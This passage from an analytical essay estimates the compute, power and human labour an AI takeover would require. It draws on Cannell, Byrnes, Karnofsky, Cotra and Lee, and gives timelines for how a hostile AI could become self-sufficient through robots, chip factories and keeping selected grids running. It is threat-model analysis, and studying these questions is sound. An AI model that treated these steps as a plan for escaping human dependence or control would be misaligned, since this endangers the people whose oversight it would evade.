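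Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when the extra agents stop helping. He also notes that AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

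The technology writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. He reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If output grows as a power of input, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the output takes about 1,000 times the input. By contrast, he notes, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, an exponent of about 1.4.

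The table shows what these exponents would mean for a company that went from one AI researcher to a million.

| Exponent | Gain from a million copies |
|---|---|
| 1.4 (assumed by Chan and colleagues) | about 190 million times |
| 1 (no duplication) | 1 million times |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times |
| 0.2 | 16 times |
| 0.1 (from OpenAI's tokens and experiments) | 4 times |

Neither end of the table is a good forecast. No real team has come near a gain of 190 million, and OpenAI's figures don't directly measure the value of extra copies. Its staff may have used the tokens for many things besides experiments, a shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments, and the experiments may have become more useful.

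Naam's other evidence comes from tests in which teams of agents worked on hard problems. In the clearest tests of larger teams, each tenfold increase in agents produced the same small gain as the one before, or less. With gains this small, extra copies could not keep up with the growing difficulty of research. He tentatively estimates that the software feedback loop has a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself, far below Tadepalli's estimate.

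There are good reasons not to extrapolate from these tests to a million copies of a better model. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by running around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of agent time, or about 420 years of full-time work for a person. Naam answers that this doesn't show OpenAI needed that many agents. But he accepts that extra agents help solve many separate problems faster, and AI research contains plenty of those, such as speeding up individual pieces of software. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's article on his blog, doubts that the limits on teams matter much while each new model is so much better than the last.

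More copies therefore probably can't make up for abilities an AI lacks. A company that halved *w* would gain more by using some of the freed computing for experiments and better models than by using all of it to add researchers.

### Weeks, years and decades

An AI company could improve its efficiency in several ways, some of which would take much longer than others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates three feedback loops on this basis, in which AI could improve AI software, chip technology or chip production.

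Software is the quickest to improve. A company can install a better program for sharing chips among agents within days and test a smaller model within weeks, but training a new model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider this training time one of the two main obstacles to a rapid intelligence explosion, along with the computing needed for experiments. They think companies could get round the delay, for instance by continuing to improve an existing model or by using more efficient algorithms to finish each training run sooner.

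Chips take longer, even if AI designs them instantly. A factory needs about three months to turn a blank wafer into finished advanced chips, and the first version often contains mistakes. Companies then have to make and install millions of chips, while the old ones keep using power. Building new factories takes years. AI could shorten many of these steps, but making, testing and installing hardware would still take time.

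Reversible, optical and brain-like hardware would probably take longest, perhaps a decade or more at the present pace, because most designs would need new production methods, new software or both. Thermodynamic limits, and Cannell's estimate of them, matter most for this hardware, because only new kinds of hardware could go far beyond the limits of conventional chips.

| Source of the gain | Likely time until use | Remaining gain |
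|---|---|---|
| Better software for existing models | Days to weeks | Unknown |
| New models | Months | Unknown |
| New conventional chips | One to several years | 40 to 1,000-fold over 2023 chips |
| New kinds of hardware | Perhaps a decade or more | Possibly much larger |

Suppose a company runs 10 million AI researchers on one gigawatt, at 100 watts each. If software improvements halve the power each one needs three times in a year, the company can then run 80 million on the same chips. A new generation of chips that is twice as efficient would raise the number to 160 million, but only after the company had replaced its old chips, perhaps two years later. If the software improvements ran out in the meantime, further growth in the number of AI researchers would have to wait for the new hardware, however good their chip designs were.

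Even if Cannell is right about the brain, therefore, a takeoff could still start fast. Efficiency limits would matter more later, when the company had used up the easy software gains and needed new chips for each further improvement. The takeoff would then slow to the speed at which factories could make those chips, unless the AI systems had already found faster ways to build things.

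## How much human labour a takeover would have to replace

AI systems would need to do mental work to gain control of the world, and that takes mostly chips and electricity. To sustain themselves without people, they would also need robots, mines, factories and a great deal of practical skill. They might therefore gain control while people still ran the power stations and chip factories.

### How many minds it would take to gain control

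Cannell argued that a sudden takeover would need far too much electricity. If matching one brain takes 10 graphics chips and 10 kilowatts, and a superintelligence needs the computing power of 10 billion brains to defeat humanity, it would need 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts. That is about five times the power humanity now gets from fuel and electricity generation.

He made a similar calculation in reply to Byrnes, who had said that an AI could reasonably use 1,000 times as much power as a brain:

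5 terawatts ÷ 20 kilowatts = 250 million AI systems

Cannell estimated that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, enough to run at most 250 million AI systems at 20 kilowatts each. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity, which would run 175 million. If 250 million systems worked nonstop at human speed, they would put in as many hours as a billion full-time employees, about the number of knowledge workers in the world. Each would draw 100 times as much power as a leading agent probably uses now, which is about 200 watts.

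Another participant in the discussion thought that 10 billion brains was at least 100,000 times too many, and that 10 million would probably be enough. Cannell then explained that his number was for inventing a much better kind of computer from scratch, which he thinks would take roughly as much intellectual work as people have put into today's chip industry. He wrote that taking over the world would probably take less. His argument is therefore mainly about how fast an AI could become superintelligent.

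Byrnes thinks 5,000 brains would be enough for a takeover. He pointed out that the Spanish conquistadors took large territories with few people, and that Hitler and Stalin each had only one brain. He had first written 5 million, based on Cannell's estimate of how many brains' worth of computing NVIDIA sold in 2021, but reduced the number when he realised that memory might be the real limit.

Kokotajlo (2020) concludes in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can sometimes defeat a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he had defeated the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had around a thousand Portuguese soldiers when he seized ports around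 the Indian Ocean, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Disease complicates the comparison. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from both a plague and a civil war. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long books on the subject. Afonso's campaign supports him, because neither plague nor civil war played a part in it. (Kokotajlo also warns that he is not a historian.)

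A more serious problem is that the conquerors had a lot of help. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spanish made up about 1% of his army. After the conquest, he still needed Mexican farmers to feed his soldiers. Hitler and Stalin likewise relied on millions of people to carry out their orders. These cases suggest that a few minds can direct a conquest, but not that they can do all the work.

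The table shows how much power each number of minds would take, at Byrnes's 20 kilowatts and at 200 watts.

| Source of the number | Minds | At 20 kW each | At 200 W each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés's landing force | 500 | 10 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Byrnes | 5,000 | 100 MW | 1 MW |
| Cannell's critic, at most | 100,000 | 2 GW | 20 MW |
| Cannell's critic, "likely enough" | 10 million | 200 GW | 2 GW |
| Cannell | 10 billion | 200,000 GW | 2,000 GW |

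New Carlisle's one gigawatt could power ten times Byrnes's 5,000 minds, even if each used 20 kilowatts. Cannell's 10 billion minds would use more than half of the world's electricity, even at 200 watts each. Whether energy limits an attempt to gain control therefore depends much more on how many minds the attempt needs than on how efficient they are.

That number also depends on how much opposition the takeover would face. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) points out that a superintelligence might face billions of capable AI agents as well as eight billion people. If most of those agents stayed on humanity's side, 10 million hostile ones would be a small minority. Kraus was reviewing the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who reply that nobody would know how to keep the other agents on humanity's side.

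### Karnofsky's argument from the number of copies

An AI might not need to be cleverer than people if there were enough copies of it. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would take 10^30 FLOP, and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP/s:

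10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could also earn money to pay for more hardware.

Recent training runs used about 10^26 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what Karnofsky assumed, but today's agents also need less computing than he assumed. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, so an agent running at 30 tokens per second does about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. By Karnofsky's method, the computing used for one of these training runs could then run about a million copies for a year. The real number is lower, because chips reach a smaller share of their top speed when they run agents than when they train a model. Such a training run might take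 100 gigawatt-hours, enough energy to run 285,000 of these agents for a year at 40 watts each.

A company also keeps its data centre after the training run ends. At 200 watts per agent, a one-gigawatt site could run 5 million agents for as long as it had power, more than the number of people in the American armed forces. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. One million copies working nonstop at ten times human speed would do as many hours of work as 42 million full-time employees. However, running agents that fast on ordinary chips would take much more power per task.

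Present hardware is well short of Karnofsky's 300 million copies per training run, though the chips shipped worldwide through 2027 might run half that number. The gap in ability is larger. Karnofsky assumed AI that could do anything a person can do from a computer, but the best agents still fail most freelance projects. The copies would also run on servers that people own and could switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder but doubts it would prevent one.

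### The workers who keep AI running

A chip starts as quartz in a mine. Other companies turn the quartz into silicon and then into wafers, and factories print circuits on the wafers with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The pseudonymous blogger dnhkng reports in *The Silicon Leash* that ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, and that a factory for advanced chips costs $20 to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. The finished chips need memory, a building, cooling and electricity. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* quotes the American government's AI plan on the need for electricians and cooling technicians to build and maintain this infrastructure.

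Nobody seems to have counted all the people in the chain that today's AI systems depend on. In the Asterisk conversation, Cotra guesses that there are tens of millions and says she would like someone to map the chain and track the number over time.

The next table gives rough estimates. The worker numbers are round figures for whole industries. AI's share of electricity is based on its 10 gigawatts in January 2026, and the other shares are guesses.

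| Industry | Workers worldwide | AI's share | Workers for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations and grids | 20 million | 0.3% | 60,000 |
| Coal, oil, gas and other fuels | 20 million | 0.1% | 20,000 |
| Mining of metals and minerals | 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Chips and chip-making machines | 2 million | 20% | 400,000 |
| Data centres | 2 million | 20% | 400,000 |
| Total | 54 million | | 890,000 |

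The table leaves out lorry drivers, sailors, builders, chemical workers and farmers. Even without them, the two totals differ by a factor of 60. The lower total would be right if industries could shrink to the size that AI needs and keep working, but often they can't. For example, a power line needs a repair crew whether it supplies a city or a single data centre.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra in Asterisk, thinks the work is too scattered for a small group to do. If a factory needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Robots might do 99% of the job, but a person still has to be there for the last 1%. Lee thinks AI could plausibly run a whole society one day by instructing people with cameras and earpieces, but that this would take tens of millions of them.

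The electricity supply might be easier to shrink than the chip supply, because data centres are concentrated in a few places. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and about a quarter of Virginia's, and one campus planned in Abu Dhabi would draw 5 gigawatts. AI systems could keep a few regional grids running and let the others fail. They couldn't shrink the chip supply chain in the same way, because ASML's chipmaking machines have no substitute.

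Cotra thinks the exact number of people AI would depend on matters a great deal. AI that depended on a million people would need cooperation from a large part of society, while AI that needed only a few thousand could rely on a small group who were willing or had no choice.

### How long chips and grids would last without people

Graphics chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so about 70% of it is less than a year old. If everyone stopped making chips tomorrow, most existing ones could keep working for at least four more years, as long as they had power and cooling.

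Power and cooling would probably fail much sooner. The Roko Report, a newsletter, imagines that people suddenly disappear. In its scenario, cooling systems begin to fail within a week, starting in hot places. Within a month, fossil-fuel plants have run out of fuel, nuclear plants have shut down and power cuts are widespread. The timeline is speculative, but the order of events is plausible, since pumps, fuel deliveries and power lines need attention far more often than chips do.

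Maintenance would be scarcer than energy. In 2025 the world's solar panels produced an average of about 317 gigawatts, some 30 times what all AI chips needed in January 2026. A commenter on LessWrong also pointed out that if only AI were using electricity, power plants could go a long time without refuelling. A month's supply of fuel for the world's power stations would then, in principle, last nearly 30 years. In practice, large power stations can't run steadily at a tiny fraction of their capacity, and somebody would still have to replace transformers, pumps and batteries as they failed.

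### Whether this dependence delays a move against humanity

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also be killing itself. Much of what engineers know about making chips is not written down, and they learn it from each other on the job. Other organisations have found this knowledge hard to copy, even with people to help them. An AI with long-term goals could not be sure that it had mastered the whole supply chain until it had tried. People would be more likely to notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacturing than one hiding its intentions.

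The argument applies only to an AI that cares about surviving, and it is much stronger against killing people than against taking control and keeping them at work. AI Impacts considers this possibility but thinks that getting all the necessary people to cooperate would be much harder than persuading a selected few. A reader objected that the post overstates the difficulties because its author never tried to solve them from the AI's point of view.

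Timothy Lee and Cotra disagree about how long AI will depend on human labour. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives less than a 10% chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within 20 years, and a 10 to 20% chance that it never does. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that it might happen within five.

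Lee's first main reason is that robots need hands as sensitive as a person's and bodies that work for years without expensive repairs, and he doubts that either is close. His second is that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that AI companies are desperate for more chips, so they have good reason to train AI on those unwritten skills while the experts are still there to teach it. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She expects that once AI can do every job in the chain, companies will deploy it within a couple of years, because much of the chain will already be running on earlier AI systems.

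Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about whether robots lack good bodies or good brains. Cotra thinks the brain is the larger problem, in which case better software would make existing robots much more useful. If Lee is right about hands and repairs, even a superintelligence would have to wait for better hardware.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do without most of this supply chain. In the scenario Kraus summarises, an AI invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, then covers the Earth with power plants. They think it would need few experiments, because it could simulate chemistry, learn more from existing data and use its first results to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees these methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that inventing such factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

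Cotra also thinks that nobody can confidently rule out this route. Living cells already copy themselves from common materials, so something of the kind is physically possible. It is unclear how long an AI would need to design a version that could also make computers and power stations. In another online discussion, one participant assumed for the sake of argument that such technology is possible and that an AI could run on a single chip, but still expected at least a year of real-world experiments.

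Byrnes suggests two slower routes. An AI with a few skilled robots and its own solar panels could rebuild industry over decades, using old chips in the meantime. If chip factories proved too difficult, it could grow brains in tanks and use them as computers, which wouldn't require a factory like TSMC's. Cannell objected that the brains would take too long to train, and Byrnes accepted that training could take ten years. But he thinks even a slow replacement for chips weakens the claim that an AI would always need the people who make them.

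### Whether AI would have reason to keep people as workers

An AI that controlled the world might keep people because they are useful. A popular version of this argument, in Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, is that a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of people because they already spend their days building server farms, making chips and mining rare earths. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They write in *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

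How much mental work a takeover would have to replace depends on *w*, the power required for each digital worker. An AI that drew 20 kilowatts and worked at human speed would have a *w* of about 6,700 watts. Feeding an American takes about 1,100 watts, counting the whole food supply, so such an AI would save energy by leaving most of the thinking to people. At a *w* of 100 watts, the AI would use an eleventh of the energy that it takes to feed a person. An AI concerned only with efficiency would therefore already have little reason to keep people for office work that it could do reliably.

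People are more useful for physical work because they already exist and have working hands, whereas robots are scarce and clumsy. A robot's body needs about as much energy as a labourer's, so the advantage doesn't come from energy use.

Suppose a $100,000 robot could do everything a labourer does, lasted five years and worked 20 hours a day, as many hours as 3.5 full-time workers. Replacing one worker would cost about $16 a day for the robot, plus 40 cents for electricity. An AI would save money by keeping any labourer who cost less than that. If the robot's price fell to $10,000, replacing a worker would cost about $2 a day, which is less than most people need to live on.

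Comparative advantage could still leave people some work, as in Restrepo's model. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people can keep trading with AI as the number of AI systems grows. One reader objected that the work may not pay enough to buy food. The labourer's wage of $2 a day is an example.

Trade also depends on people keeping their property. An AI that had taken control could compare what people produce with what it could make from the resources they use. The average person uses about 2,400 watts from fuel and electricity generation, enough to run 24 digital workers at 100 watts each. The AI could keep some people and give them much less, or keep only those who did something machines still could not.

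Timothy Lee thinks companies could need many human workers for a long time. He expects them to use specialised robots for 95 to 99% of a job and hire people to carry parts, unload lorries and repair the machines. *The industrial explosion* also predicts that people will keep the physical tasks at which they have the strongest advantage until robots do every task better. A hostile AI would then have a reason to keep workers as long as the supply chain still included tasks that only people could do. If it could foresee when the last of those tasks would disappear, its need for people would protect them only until then.

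### Two timelines to self-sufficiency

These timelines start from a hypothetical year 0, when AI systems can do every job in the supply chain and somebody has designed a robot good enough for the physical ones. They leave out the time before that because Timothy Lee would put year 0 decades away and Cotra would put it much sooner.

A leading AI agent currently draws 200 watts, so half of the 10 gigawatts that AI chips needed in January 2026 would run 25 million agents. If computing became a hundred times more efficient, each agent would draw 2 watts and the same power would run 2.5 billion, but the robots' bodies would be unchanged.

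Replacing 54 million workers would take about 15 million robots, each working 20 hours a day. Assume that factories make 300,000 robots in the first year, 1 million in the second and 3 million in the third, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière think the industry could clearly reach in an emergency. If output then doubles every year, factories will have made 15 million robots after about four and a half years. The other times in the table are rough assumptions.

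| Step | At present efficiency | After a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Power for 25 million agents | 5 GW | 50 MW |
| Finding enough agents to direct human workers | Immediate | Immediate |
| Learning the unwritten skills | Years 0 to 2 | Year 0 to 1 |
| Making 15 million robots | Years 0 to 4.5 | Years 0 to 4.5 |
| Building chip factories that robots can run | Years 2 to 6 | Years 1 to 5 |
| Correcting mistakes and installing the first chips | Years 6 to 7 | Years 5 to 6 |
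| How long existing chips would last | About 5 years | Possibly decades |

The hundredfold gain brings self-sufficiency forward by only a year, from year 7 to year 6. More agents can read every manual, plan every factory and compare the results of every test, but they can't make concrete set faster, and a wafer still takes about three months to become a finished chip. They also wouldn't shorten a test of whether a robot's elbow lasts two years, although they might design an elbow that needed less testing.

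The last row could matter more than the year saved. At present efficiency, an AI that lost its human workers in year 4.5, when the robots were ready, would have about five years to get its own chip factories working before most of its chips wore out. If efficiency improved a hundredfold, it could run the same 25 million agents on 1% of its chips and keep the rest as spares. It could then keep running for decades without making new chips, as long as the robots could maintain the power supply, the cooling and each other. Such a gain would weaken AI Impacts' argument that an AI has to master the whole supply chain before it can do without people.

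These dates depend more on other assumptions than on efficiency. If robots could take over existing chip factories instead of building new ones, both timelines would shorten to about four and a half years. If only the 890,000 workers in AI's own share of the supply chain had to be replaced, 250,000 robots would be enough, and factories could make those within the first year. Learning the unwritten skills would then be the slowest step. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about microscopic factories, an AI could skip most of the steps in the table, and 2.5 billion agents instead of 25 million might help it invent those factories sooner.

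The agents' power needs would delay self-sufficiency only if AI were much less efficient than it is now. Directing 54 million people who work in three shifts takes about 18 million agents at a time. At 200 watts each, the agents would draw 3.6 gigawatts, which AI companies already have. At Byrnes's figure of 20 kilowatts each, they would draw 360 gigawatts. If the 5 gigawatts available for agents doubled every year, it would take more than six years to reach 360 gigawatts, and by then the robots would have been ready for well over a year.
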